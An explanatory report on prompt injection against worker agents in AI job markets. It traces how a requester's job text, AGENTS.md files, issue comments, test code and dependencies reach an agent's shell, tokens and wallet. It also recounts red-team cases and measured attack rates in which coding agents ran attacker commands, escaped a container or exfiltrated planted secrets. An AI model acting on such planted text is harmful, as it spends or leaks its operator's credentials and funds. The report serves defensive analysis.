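# Prompt injection in agent job markets: how a requester's text can reach a worker agent's tools and wallet

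## What is an agent job market, and how does a job pass through it?

An agent job market is a marketplace where one party posts a paid task and an AI agent run by someone else does the work and collects the money. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the broader term "AI labour market" for a decentralised system in which agents negotiate, contract for and fulfil work on their own. A number of agent job markets have opened since 2025, several on public blockchains. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one on 30 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

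The requester is the person or agent that posts a job and pays for it. The worker is the agent that does the job. The operator is the person or firm that runs the worker and owns its accounts, credentials and money.

### What a worker consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model inside ordinary software that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output. At each step, the software combines the operator's instructions, the history so far and any material the job involves into one long text, called the prompt. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. The model's output may be a plain answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to take an action such as running a shell command, fetching a page or sending a payment. The software executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs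 the model again. The model can therefore affect a file or a balance only through the software, which acts on what the model wrote.

A crypto wallet is essentially a private key, a secret number that software uses to sign transfers. Anyone who can get the wallet to sign a transfer can spend from it, and there is usually no bank to reverse the payment. Agent jobs are commonly priced in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a blockchain token designed to stay worth one US dollar. A worker with its own wallet fits the definition of an "autonomous financial agent" in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The term applies only to software that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions, deals with outside systems and needs no human approval for each payment.

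In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the job is over. On a blockchain, the third party can be a smart contract, a program stored on the chain that releases the money only under the conditions in its code.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model act on an attacker's instructions instead of those of the party it serves. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as a visitor to a shop's chatbot might. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a code file.

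In an invented job that serves as the example from here on, a requester offers 40 USDC for repairing a date parser, the part of a program that turns written dates into values a computer can sort. The worker that takes the job has a shell, so it can run commands on its machine. It also has a token for a code-hosting service, which works much like a password, and a wallet holding 500 USDC. The operator stands to earn at most 40 USDC, while the wallet alone holds 12.5 times that.

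### The life of a job under ERC-8183

ERC-8183 is a proposal for a common escrow interface on Ethereum, the blockchain on which much of this activity runs directly or indirectly. Crapis, Lim and colleagues published it on 25 February 2026, and it was still a draft in late November. They proposed it partly because agents were already paying each other without escrow or verification. According to Mao and colleagues, the proposers cited more than $3 million in such payments, though nobody has audited that figure.

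The draft has three roles, each just a blockchain address. The client is the requester, the provider is the worker, and the evaluator decides whether the work is good enough for payment. Each job has one evaluator, which the requester names when creating the job. The evaluator may be the requester, an outside party, or a smart contract that runs some check.

A job record holds the three addresses, a description, a budget, an expiry time, a status and, optionally, the address of a "hook", an extra contract that can add rules such as bidding or an allowlist. Only the description is free text. The draft has no separate fields for acceptance criteria (the conditions the work must meet), attachments or messages, so these have to go into the description or be sent outside the chain. The chain stores only a 32-byte reference to the finished work, typically a hash, or short fingerprint, of a file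 kept elsewhere.

The example job becomes Open when the requester creates its record. The requester can name a worker immediately or collect bids first, but must choose a worker before paying into the contract. The two sides then settle the price. The draft's text lets either side set the budget, although its reference code lets only the worker do so. The requester pays 40 USDC into the contract, and the job becomes Funded. After that, a requester that isn't also the evaluator cannot withdraw the money before expiry, which protects a worker that has already started. The worker repairs the parser and submits a reference to the patch, and the job becomes Submitted. The evaluator then completes or rejects the job. If neither happens before the expiry time, anyone may trigger a refund.

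| Change of state | Who may cause it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Open → Funded | Requester | The budget moves into escrow |
| Open → Rejected | Requester | Nothing is in escrow yet |
| Funded → Submitted | Worker | Stays in escrow |
| Funded → Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the requester |
| Funded → Expired | Anyone, after the expiry time | Returns to the requester |
| Submitted → Completed | Evaluator | Goes to the worker, less any fee |
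| Submitted → Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the requester |
| Submitted → Expired | Anyone, after the expiry time | Returns to the requester |

Completed, Rejected and Expired are final states, and the draft provides no appeal, so a great deal depends on the evaluator. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for agent economies, points out that an escrow can work as designed and still pay out on an approval only weakly related to the quality of the work.

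Whether a party is a human or a program makes no difference to the escrow, but it matters who reads the description field. A language model may carry out a strange order in the middle of a job post, while a human freelancer would probably ignore it. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, some readers thought the draft's name oversold it. One commenter observed that credit card companies also use escrow and that nothing in the draft is especially "agentic", and another noted that the protocol does not distinguish between humans and programs.

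### Four markets and their size

Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol is the largest of the four by its own numbers, and ERC-8183 grew out of it. Virtuals is a platform for creating AI agents and selling tokens tied to them. It runs on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. Under the protocol, the agents negotiate and sign an agreement, then put the payment and the deliverable into escrow. An evaluator agent assesses the result, and the contract pays the worker or refunds the requester. The evaluator is often a language model. Google Cloud's customer story *Virtuals Protocol* describes how Gemini 3 Flash compares the original request, the negotiated terms and the output, and how its result determines whether a job counts as completed.

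*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), an academic analysis, counts over 17,000 agents launched on Virtuals by September 2025, though Google Cloud mentions only about 1,300 that consumers can reach through the platform's concierge agent. The sources for turnover are weaker. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a vendor's blog, reports $479 million of "agentic GDP" (Virtuals' own measure of agents' total economic output), 1.77 million completed jobs and $1.16 million in cumulative agent revenue as of March 2026. None of these figures is audited. They work out at about $270 of output per job but only 66 cents of revenue, so agentic GDP can't mainly be what workers earn.

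A company announcement in SalesTechStar, *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, also promised a subsidy of up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services through the protocol. That monthly maximum is close to the total those agents had earned by March. *The Machine as Buyer* (Vaughn, 2026), a column under what appears to be an AI byline, points out that such payments reward simulated trade as well as real trade. It also reports a new integration on 14 July 2026 that let robots hire agents through the protocol, so the market was running then.

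Claw Earn is far smaller and easier to inspect. According to AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn*, the operator's own page, it was live in beta in mid-November 2026, with escrow in USDC on Base and a 10% platform fee. The worker also puts down a stake before starting. An older description, AI Agent Store's *AI Agent Jobs for AI to Human Work with Trustless USDC Escrow*, gives the stake as a flat 10% of the bounty. A newcomer now stakes 30% on the first completed task, 20% on the next two, and 10% after that. On the example job, those stakes are 12, 8 and 4 USDC, and the worker would receive 36 USDC after the fee, plus its stake. If the requester does not respond within 48 hours of delivery, the contract pays the worker, which is the opposite of what happens in ERC-8183.

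Requesters on Claw Earn can also switch on "instant start", which gives the job to the first eligible agent. New agents may start jobs of up to 100 USDC this way. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Agent API Reference* (2026) recommends that agents check for open tasks every one to two minutes, so the example job could reach a worker within minutes of posting, before any human on the operator's side had looked at it.

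There isn't much work on offer, though. In early June 2026, the open tasks on AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Marketplace* were four near-identical offers to pay for recruiting new requesters. In September, the site listed about twenty finished, expired or cancelled tasks. Most were for backlinks and promotion, and one was to install and review a software kit. In late October, the site showed a single task in progress.

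On BountyBook, software judges the work from the start. The founder, who posts as patrulo, launched the market on 25 February 2026 (*BountyBook*, 2026) with a language model as its "oracle", a service that feeds an outside judgement into a smart contract. The oracle compares the output with the specification, and a pass releases the escrow. Browserless' *Find and Earn USDC Bounties on BountyBook* (2026), a set of instructions for agents captured from a live session, describes jobs with an instructions field and a separate success condition, which may be a list of required data fields, a rubric, or test code supplied with the job. A worker claims a job, typically for 24 hours, submits its output and gets the verdict in the same exchange. BountyBook keeps 4% of a successful bounty, which would leave 38.40 USDC from the example job. At launch, the market had paid out $2 in total. The sample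 response on the Browserless page shows 127 open jobs, and its two worked examples pay $5.00 and $2.50. That page, last updated on 13 July 2026, is the most recent sign that the market was operating.

Bounties on GitHub issues are older and less formal. GitHub is the largest site for hosting code, and an issue there is a public note describing a bug or a wanted feature. A project promises a reward for an issue, a contributor proposes a change, and the maintainer who accepts it pays. The issue text is the job text, and the worker often has only the project's word that it will pay. *Awesome Agent Bounties* lists projects that pay both human contributors and AI agents. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-agent-bounties* (2026) dates the list to 18 March 2026 and its last change to 2 April. One listed project, RustChain, offers 1 to 200 of its own tokens, or $0.10 to $20 at its stated price of ten cents each.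 Another, the security programme Immunefi, advertises rewards from $1,000 to over $10 million. A worker has to check each project to find out whether it still pays, and there is no overall total because no single operator runs the bounties.

Counts from any of these markets need care, even when they come directly from a blockchain. Blockworks' *Virtuals*, a chart of jobs started on the Virtuals protocol, notes that a job started need not be a job completed. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402, a protocol for small automatic payments over the web. They concluded that its hundreds of millions of payments cannot be read as adoption, because an interested party can produce them at almost no cost and nothing on the chain shows who controls a payment. Job counts have the same problem wherever one party can hold several wallets. On this evidence,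 the markets exist and strangers' jobs do reach agents, but the amount of genuine work passing through them is unknown.

### Who is on the other side

A requester can itself be an agent, and the same agent can be a worker on another job. patrulo hoped that an agent would take a $50 research bounty, split it into parts at $12 each, let other agents do them and keep the difference. On another market, TaskMarket, the self-described AI agent Zhang registered as a worker and expected that it might one day post bounties of its own (*Earn USDC Completing AI Agent Bounties on TaskMarket*). *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a laboratory market in which 25 agents could all both post tasks and bid on them, and over repeated rounds they gradually took on separate roles that nobody had assigned. When a worker subcontracts a job, it can pass the original requester's words into a new job, where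 they reach a second worker whose operator never dealt with that requester.

The worker's operator usually doesn't know who the requester is. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that the infrastructure around ERC-8183 is open to anyone and does not necessarily tie an agent's identity to a verified person or firm. On Claw Earn, any funded wallet can take part, and AI Agent Store leaves identity checks out of the contracts to keep entry easy.

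The job text in the example comes from a stranger, and it arrives in the prompt of an agent with a shell, a code-hosting token and 500 USDC. An assistant that summarises web pages can treat any instruction it finds in a page as suspect, but the worker has to follow the stranger's instructions to do the repair and get paid. Because the worker serves its operator, not the stranger, it or the software around it needs a way to follow those instructions only as far as repairing the date parser requires.

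## How does a requester's text become part of a worker's prompt?

The job text reaches the model through several pieces of ordinary software that find the job, fetch its record, paste parts of it into a prompt and start the model. This path is easiest to follow on Wuselverse, a small agent job market its developer runs as a weekend experiment. Wuselverse records escrow in an internal ledger instead of using a smart contract, but this doesn't affect what the model reads.

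### From the job board to the model

A worker finds out about a job either by polling, which means asking the market at intervals, or by notification. The documentation for OpenTask, a market where agents hire other agents, recommends combining the two by polling a count of unread notifications and fetching the job's details only when the count changes. The count is a number, so no stranger's text reaches the worker at that stage.

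According to Wuselverse's *Deep Dive* (2026), the platform finds agents for a job by comparing the capabilities the job requires with those each agent declared at registration. A single shared label such as "security-scan" counts as a match. If the operator has switched on automatic bidding, the platform calculates a price from a preset rule and bids within milliseconds. In one worked example, the rule is 80% of the budget, so the platform bids $120 on a $150 job. At this point neither a language model nor the operator has read the description. The developer considers it a drawback that an agent with automatic bidding can't decline a particular job that matches its capabilities. Workers that bid for themselves may not read the description either. The sample worker in Wuselverse's guide for agent developers bids on any job labelled "code-review" without checking the description.

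The requester then chooses among the bids, so a dishonest requester can choose its target. OpenTask makes this easier because agents there publish their capabilities, including the tools they use, and anyone can search the listings by tool. One sample listing names GitHub and a shell. The search helps requesters find specialists, but it also lets an attacker find agents that have a shell. A requester can then send a single agent an unlisted job that no other worker can read.

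Once the requester accepts a bid, Wuselverse delivers the job in one of three ways. Some agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They receive a structured record with a title, a description and requirements, and the operator's code determines what the model sees. Agents behind a chat interface receive a web request. The rest are Claude Managed Agents, which the AI company Anthropic hosts. The operator registers a model, a set of tools and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before everything else. The agent runs only when someone opens a session and sends it a message.

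For these agents, Wuselverse opens the session itself. The documented call specifies the agent, the environment it should run in, and a content field consisting of the word "Task:" and the job text. That word is all the template adds when it joins the requester's text to the operator's instructions. Wuselverse's *How AI Agents Get Hired* (2026) describes this step as feeding the task description and success criteria into a fresh Claude instance. The guide's example setup also gives the agent unrestricted network access and a standard set of tools that includes a shell.

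According to Wuselverse (2026), an early version of the platform added two things to the system prompt: an instruction to report the result to a given web address, and a bearer token, which is a credential that works for whoever holds it. The agent successfully sent the report with a shell command. The developer later had the platform collect the result itself, so that delivery would no longer depend on the model writing a correct web request. This also improved security, because the prompt no longer needed to contain a credential. The token could only complete one job, so exposing it would have done little harm, but putting a wallet's private key in the prompt would have put the whole balance at risk.

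To join Wuselverse, an agent must pass a structural check and then a language model's assessment against the platform's policy. The developer describes no such check for jobs.

After the session opens, the model plans its work and the loop of tool calls begins, with each result added to the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of shopping agents, write this loop down formally. At step *t* the agent has a history

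*hₜ* = {*x*, *o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ*}

where *x* is the user's task, each *o* is something the agent observed, such as a web page, and each *a* is an action it took. The next action depends on the whole history: *aₜ* = *A*(*hₜ*), where *A* is the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent has no reliable way to treat *x* as instruction and the observations as data.

In their shopping experiments, the shopper supplies *x*, and an attacker using indirect injection can write only into the observations, for example through a product review. In a job market, a stranger supplies much of *x* as well. Requesters ordinarily write the worker's task, so the requester of the date parser repair doesn't have to smuggle text into it.

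### The entry points

The title is the shortest piece of job text, at 3 to 120 characters on OpenTask, but it reaches the most workers. A request for open jobs returns many titles, with budgets and the posters' display names. If a worker uses its model to choose among them, its prompt includes short texts from dozens of strangers, including some whose jobs the worker will never accept.

A description can hold far more text. OpenTask allows up to 20,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 words, and the ERC-8183 draft sets no length limit on its free-text description. The event that announces a new job omits the description, so the worker's software has to read it from the job record. In the draft's security considerations, Crapis and colleagues discuss dishonest evaluators, unsafe token transfers and faulty hook contracts, but not a language model reading the description. The omission is understandable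 because a payment contract stores the description without interpreting it, but anyone who builds a worker on the standard has to guard against prompt injection on their own.

OpenTask also lets requesters edit a description after posting. The platform saves a snapshot of the terms in the contract only when the requester hires someone, so a worker that screened the text before bidding needs to screen the snapshot too.

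A worker can treat a remark in the job description as background, but it has to meet the acceptance criteria to be paid. The two criteria in Wuselverse's sample job are that all serious known vulnerabilities are fixed and that the tests pass. Some markets also accept test code as a criterion, and a worker may run that code as well as read it.

A worker may see some of the job text only after it has committed to the job. On Claw Earn, according to AI Agent Store, the worker uses its staked wallet to reveal a job's private details. A newcomer taking the example job would have staked 12 USDC before its software could check those details.

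Linked pages and files reach the prompt later, as tool results, so a filter that checks only the job record will miss them. The requester can change a linked page after posting the job. Someone other than the requester may also have written the page, as with a library's documentation or an old forum thread.

Repository instruction files are easy to overlook because they can load automatically. AWS's *Prompt guide* describes a sample platform for unattended coding agents. When a task starts, the agent loads certain instruction files from the repository and places them alongside the system prompt. This is convenient when one firm owns the repository and runs the agent. If a worker with the same setup took the date parser job, it would load the requester's standing instructions next to its operator's.

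The AWS agent also loads a settings file from the repository, and any hooks in that file stay active. These hooks are commands that the agent software runs automatically at set moments, so an attacker who can write one can run commands without persuading the model. They are unrelated to ERC-8183's hook contracts.

The same platform builds prompts from GitHub issues, which matters for bounties on those issues. It inserts the issue's title, body and comments, with each comment under its writer's name, and puts the task description last. People other than the requester and the operator can usually comment on a public issue. If the prompt exceeds about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), the platform drops the oldest comments first, so recent comments are the most likely to stay in the prompt.

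Chat messages let the requester keep writing during the job. OpenTask has public comments on jobs and private threads for bids and contracts. On OKX's marketplace, agents exchange messages over end-to-end encrypted channels, which protects the parties' privacy but probably also prevents the marketplace from screening messages in transit. Under the worker instructions in OKX (2026), the agent handles these messages in a separate session without step-by-step involvement from its user.

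OKX sends messages from other agents and notices of blockchain events to the same set of task instructions. The notices have a source field set to "system". Ordinary software can check that field before the model runs. Inside the prompt, that field is just text, and a requester can type the same word in a message.

The last requester text to reach a worker is the reason for a rejection. On Wuselverse, a requester who disputes a delivery has to give a reason, and on OpenTask a worker may resubmit after a rejection. By then the worker has done the work but hasn't been paid, and the requester has seen how it responds to instructions. The requester can present a further demand as feedback. ERC-8183 leaves much less room for this, since a rejection is final and the on-chain reason is only 32 bytes long, typically a hash. An evaluator could still send a longer explanation off-chain.

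### The assembled prompt for the example job

Suppose the operator's software combines the elements above. Partway through the date parser repair, the model's input might look like this, from top to bottom:

| Part of the prompt | Content in the example job | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Complete coding jobs, follow the operator's limits | Operator |
| Tool list | Shell, code hosting, wallet, with a description of each | Developers of the agent software and tools |
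| Market instructions | How to fetch a job and submit the work | Marketplace |
| Repository instruction files | Project conventions and build commands | Anyone with write access to the repository, probably the requester |
| Job details | Job number, price of 40 USDC, expiry time | Marketplace software, using values the parties set |
| Title | Repair the date parser | Requester |
| Description | Which dates fail and where the code is | Requester |
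| Acceptance criteria | Formats to support, tests to pass | Requester |
| Messages | Answers to questions, changes to the job | Requester, and others if the thread is public |
| Earlier steps | The worker's plan and tool calls so far | Model, on the basis of everything above |
| Tool results | Source code, test output, linked pages | Requester, library authors, other strangers |

The model receives one long run of text without the table's last column, and any label showing who wrote a passage is also part of that text. The software can mark passages more clearly or keep parts separate, but a working system may do little of either, as the one-word template on Wuselverse shows.

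As the job goes on, it also becomes harder to tell who wrote which parts of the prompt. If a line in a linked page leads the model to add a step to its plan, that step appears in the next prompt as the model's own earlier decision, and there may be no record that a stranger suggested it.

### Why "treat it as data" does not settle the matter

*Agent to Agent Task Platform* (2026), an audit by the registry ClawHub of OpenTask's instructions for agents, recommends treating task descriptions and other agents' messages as untrusted external content. The advice is sound, but a worker that followed no instructions in the job text would never repair the date parser.

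The worker instead has to separate authority over the task from authority over resources. The requester may decide what the finished work should be, including which date formats the parser must accept, what it should do with two-digit years and which tests have to pass. Authority over resources belongs to the operator, who decides what the shell, the token and the wallet are for and who may learn what they contain. By taking the job, the operator lets the requester make some use of those resources, but only for the repair.

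In practice the two overlap, because almost every step of the task uses a resource. The worker needs the shell to run the project's tests and the code-hosting token to submit the patch. If a library is missing, the worker must download and run third-party code. Sorting the job text into orders and information therefore doesn't help much. Sorting the tools into safe and dangerous ones doesn't either, because the token that lets the worker submit a patch to the requester's repository also lets it read the operator's private repositories if the token's permissions are broad enough.

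A harmful demand can also look ordinary. An acceptance criterion might require a full record of the machine's settings so that the maintainers can reproduce the fault. Maintainers often ask for this kind of record, but on many machines the settings include passwords and access tokens. Another criterion might require the worker to buy a small set of test data, with repayment when the job is accepted. An honest requester could have written either criterion. Neither includes a command to ignore the model's instructions, so a filter that searches for text resembling an attack has little to detect.

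In Wang and colleagues' controlled tests on shopping agents, the success of an attack varied with how closely the attacker's goal matched the user's. They call it "stealthy parasitism" when the attack works and the agent still completes its task. In the example job, the operator might see a repaired parser and a payment of 40 USDC and have no reason to investigate.

A worker agent that refused everything suspicious would lose work. One task listed on Claw Earn was to install and review a software kit, which required running a stranger's software. Whether to accept such a task depends on facts that aren't in the job text and that the model may not know, such as what else is on the machine, what the token gives access to, and how much the operator will risk for 40 USDC.

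Delimiters around the job text, or training that ranks the operator's instructions first, can help a model work out who wrote a sentence, but they don't determine whether a requester's instruction is within the scope of the job. An operator can decide some of these cases in advance. For example, the software can block every job from triggering a payment from the wallet, however reasonable the request sounds.

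### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses one party's authority on behalf of another. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler maintained a file there with statistics on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

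Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and couldn't find one. The compiler could have rejected any file outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have rejected all files in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory, and the name hadn't existed when the programmers wrote the code. Banning the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy argued that the code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence.

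He traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, writing that it "serves two masters". It used the user's authority for the debugging output and its own licence for the statistics, but it could not specify which one the operating system should apply.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. With it, the compiler could have tried to open the billing file on the user's authority alone, and the system would have refused. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the scheme covered only files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it just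 by knowing its name.

Much of this applies to the example job, where the worker is in the compiler's position, the requester is the user, and the operator's token and wallet correspond to the licence. The requester can't spend the 500 USDC directly but can ask the worker to spend it. Filtering suspicious phrases presents a problem similar to Hardy's with forbidden names, since honest requests may contain the same words. His point about timing also applies, because the same agent may have handled strangers' text for months with little risk until the operator gave it a wallet.

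The comparison is weaker on what went wrong inside the program. The compiler had separate routines for statistics and debugging output, and lacked only a way to express that difference to the operating system. A language model has no such fixed routines, and the requester's text can affect both which action it chooses and that action's target. Letting the model choose between two authorities would not be enough, because the job text could influence that choice too. Software outside the model would have to assign the permissions, preferably before the model reads anything from the requester.

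Hardy's user had files and could lend the compiler access to one of them, whereas the requester of the example job brings a payment and perhaps access to a repository. The shell, the token and the wallet all belong to the operator. In a capability design, the requester would supply access to that one repository, so the worker wouldn't need a broad token of its own. This would keep the worker out of the operator's other repositories, but a misled worker could still put a harmful change into the repository it was supposed to repair, because it would need access to that repository to do the job.

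Hardy also mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse, in which someone runs a program and so gives it their own authority. A worker that runs code supplied by the requester has this problem too, even if the model reads all of the requester's text correctly.

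## What changes when the job includes test code?

The worker's model reads test code as text, and its machine runs the code as a program. Comments, function names and test failure messages can carry instructions to the model, like any other job text. Running the file creates a separate risk, because a program started from the worker's shell normally has the worker's permissions. The program can open the worker's files and use the worker's network connection even if nothing misled the model.

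Harmful code in a test file takes effect as soon as the tests run, whereas a hidden instruction has no effect if the model ignores it. The model may run the tests simply to check that the date parser the requester wants works.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a permission system for coding agents, sorts the effects of an agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing commands. Executing commands is the broadest, because an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets and install more software. The paper also counts test runner output as a route for prompt injection. A test runner finds and runs a project's tests, and a tampered one can print an instruction, which the model then reads as a test result.

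### An ordinary coding job, step by step

To repair the date parser, the worker would copy (clone) the requester's repository to its machine, install the libraries the project needs, run the tests, read the output, and change the code until the tests pass. The model chooses each command, but a single command can run a lot of code the model hasn't read.

| Step | What can run automatically | Whose code it is |
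|---|---|---|
| Clone the repository | Usually nothing during the copy itself, though the agent software may run hooks from a settings file when it opens the folder | Requester |
| Install dependencies | Install scripts and build steps | Library authors, and the requester for the project's own scripts |
| Run the tests | Test configuration and setup files, then the tests and the parser | Requester and library authors |
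| Read the output | Nothing, but the text enters the prompt | Whoever wrote the code that printed it |
| Retry | The tests again, plus any command the model adds to fix an error | All of the above, and the authors of anything newly installed |

Dependencies are outside libraries that a project's code uses. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, looks up their names in a public registry and downloads them. Those libraries have dependencies too, so a short list of dependencies can bring in hundreds of packages. Depending on the package manager and its settings, some packages run a script during installation, before the worker has used the library. The requester chooses the names on the list, but most of the code comes from people neither the requester nor the worker knows.

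Before the first test, the test runner automatically loads configuration and setup files, which are often ordinary programs. Legitimate projects need them, for example to start a temporary database. Even a worker that requests only one test will often run these files.

No code runs when the model reads the output, but the text can influence the next command the agent runs. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how researchers at the security company Tenet wrote a fake error report whose "Resolution" section contained a command to download and run a package that Tenet controlled. The coding agent ran the command. Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code during a trial that ended in June 2026. Tenet's text arrived in an error report, but a failing test also produces an error message, and genuine error messages often suggest a fix.

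When an agent retries after an error, it runs commands that nobody planned. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated this with a repository that contained no obvious malicious code. According to Digital Citizen's *Researchers Show How AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Running Malware*, the agent followed the setup instructions, met an error the researchers had arranged, and ran more commands to get past it. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* identifies the agent as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The extra commands fetched and ran a program that opened a remote connection to the developer's machine.

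### How reading can lead to running

Instruction files combine the two risks, because the model reads them as guidance and may then run whatever they specify. Such a file is commonly named AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads it from the folder it starts in. Claude Code has done the same since September 2026 if the folder has no CLAUDE.md, its own equivalent, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

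In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes the file as 13 KB of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the file presented the installation as tool setup to be done before the user's task.

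The package never ran on the customer's machine. Forever Security then gave the same file to Codex in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. VPNLab.io reports that the attack succeeded in over 90% of the company's Codex tests. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and the figures are its own. It doesn't know how the file got into the folder, but it showed that a web page can save such a file there without the user clicking anything.

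A requester wouldn't need that trick, because they can put an AGENTS.md file directly in the repository where the worker starts. Attackers have apparently begun planting such files. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) says that the security company JFrog found 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files in late October. That figure is second-hand and doesn't show how many agents obeyed the files.

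The text of an issue can have the same effect. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that their IBM Research team ran in 2025, one of them on a commercial assistant for GitHub issues. When a repository's owner tagged an issue, the assistant copied the repository, looked for the bug and proposed a fix. Anyone allowed to open an issue could therefore write text that the assistant would read if the owner tagged the issue.

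The assistant did not reproduce the reported bug. It compared the error messages in the issue with the code, and when they conflicted, it often trusted the issue. The testers could therefore invent an error and get the assistant to change its own copy of the code to match, which affected the fix it recommended.

The testers also used the issue text to run their own programs. The assistant could use only approved shell commands, but some of these had little-known features that start other programs. The testers used those features to take control of the container, the walled-off environment in which the assistant ran. From there they could reach storage with copies of other customers' repositories. They also found a way to hide instructions in formatting that GitHub doesn't display, so an owner would see what looked like a harmless bug report and tag it. The developers had treated the tag as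 consent to everything the assistant did afterwards. In an agent job market, there may be no one to look at the issue at all.

Eykholt and colleagues tested one issue assistant in a separate test deployment, so their findings show that this path exists but not how often it would work elsewhere. They also noticed that the assistant posted detailed replies when an attack failed, which would let an attacker practise on a private repository first. A dishonest requester could practise similarly by posting a few cheap jobs.

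Running only commands that come from a project's maintainers wouldn't help much in the example job, since the requester probably is the maintainer. Agents can also misjudge who wrote a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI generally refused commands from unknown commenters on an issue, but a specially written comment could make them mistake an outsider for a maintainer and run the outsider's command.

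### What happens when agents run poisoned tests

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, come closest to measuring the risk in the example job. They took 20 real open-source projects and added code that would send a planted secret to an outside server. They asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. For setup tasks, they put the added code, or a call to it, in the build configuration. For the other tasks, they used a test file. Across 1,920 runs, they varied the task, the wording of the request and the guidance the agent received. An attack counted as successful only if the secret reached the server.

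The attacks succeeded in 45.5% of the runs where the task was to run the tests, compared with 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Zhu and colleagues explain that the rates for fixes were low because the agent inspected and changed selected code, and was less likely to execute the poisoned file. Although the example job is a bug fix, 45.5% is probably a better guide than 8.6% when payment depends on passing the requester's tests, because the worker has to execute them.

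The agent's warnings also depended on its task. In two matched runs on the same project, the agent setting up the project warned about a suspicious install hook before anything ran. The agent running the tests read a poisoned setup file, took it for a normal part of the tests, and kept fixing errors and rerunning them.

A further breakdown of the results separates reading the poisoned file from running it. In test-running tasks, the agent read the file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. The overall success rate in this breakdown was 44.7%. These figures imply that the attack also succeeded in about 27% of the runs in which the agent never read the file. Resistance to prompt injection could not have prevented those successes, because the model hadn't seen the text.

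Some of the agents also had explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. These agents gave more warnings, but the rules did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

The experiment tested only data theft and let agents act without human approval, as an unattended worker would. The rates also varied by agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant of the four combinations tested, and newer models may do better. In all four, attacks succeeded most often and drew the fewest warnings when the agent ran tests.

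### Why reading the code first helps only in part

A worker agent can catch some attacks by reading the code before running it, as the install hook in the matched pair shows. For a small date parser, reading the test files, setup files and list of dependencies might take a few minutes and would probably expose a crude attempt to copy a wallet key.

The dependencies contain much more code, and an attacker can put the trigger somewhere a reviewer doesn't expect. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a worm (a self-spreading program) that published 57 malicious npm packages in June 2026. The packages started their harmful code from a build file, so scanners that check install scripts missed them.

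The harmful code may not be in the repository when the worker reads it. In the 0DIN demonstration, the agent fetched it from the internet during setup. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to notice that an ordinary-looking setup command downloaded a program, and then examine that program.

A package name can also become dangerous after an honest author has written it down. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a study of 8,265 documentation files that companies publish for AI systems to read. In 120 of them, the researchers found names of packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names and published packages that reported back when run. Within an hour, they received a report from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Their records showed that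 coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved in the installations. Reading the documents carefully would not have revealed the danger to an agent, because they contained only the company's genuine instructions.

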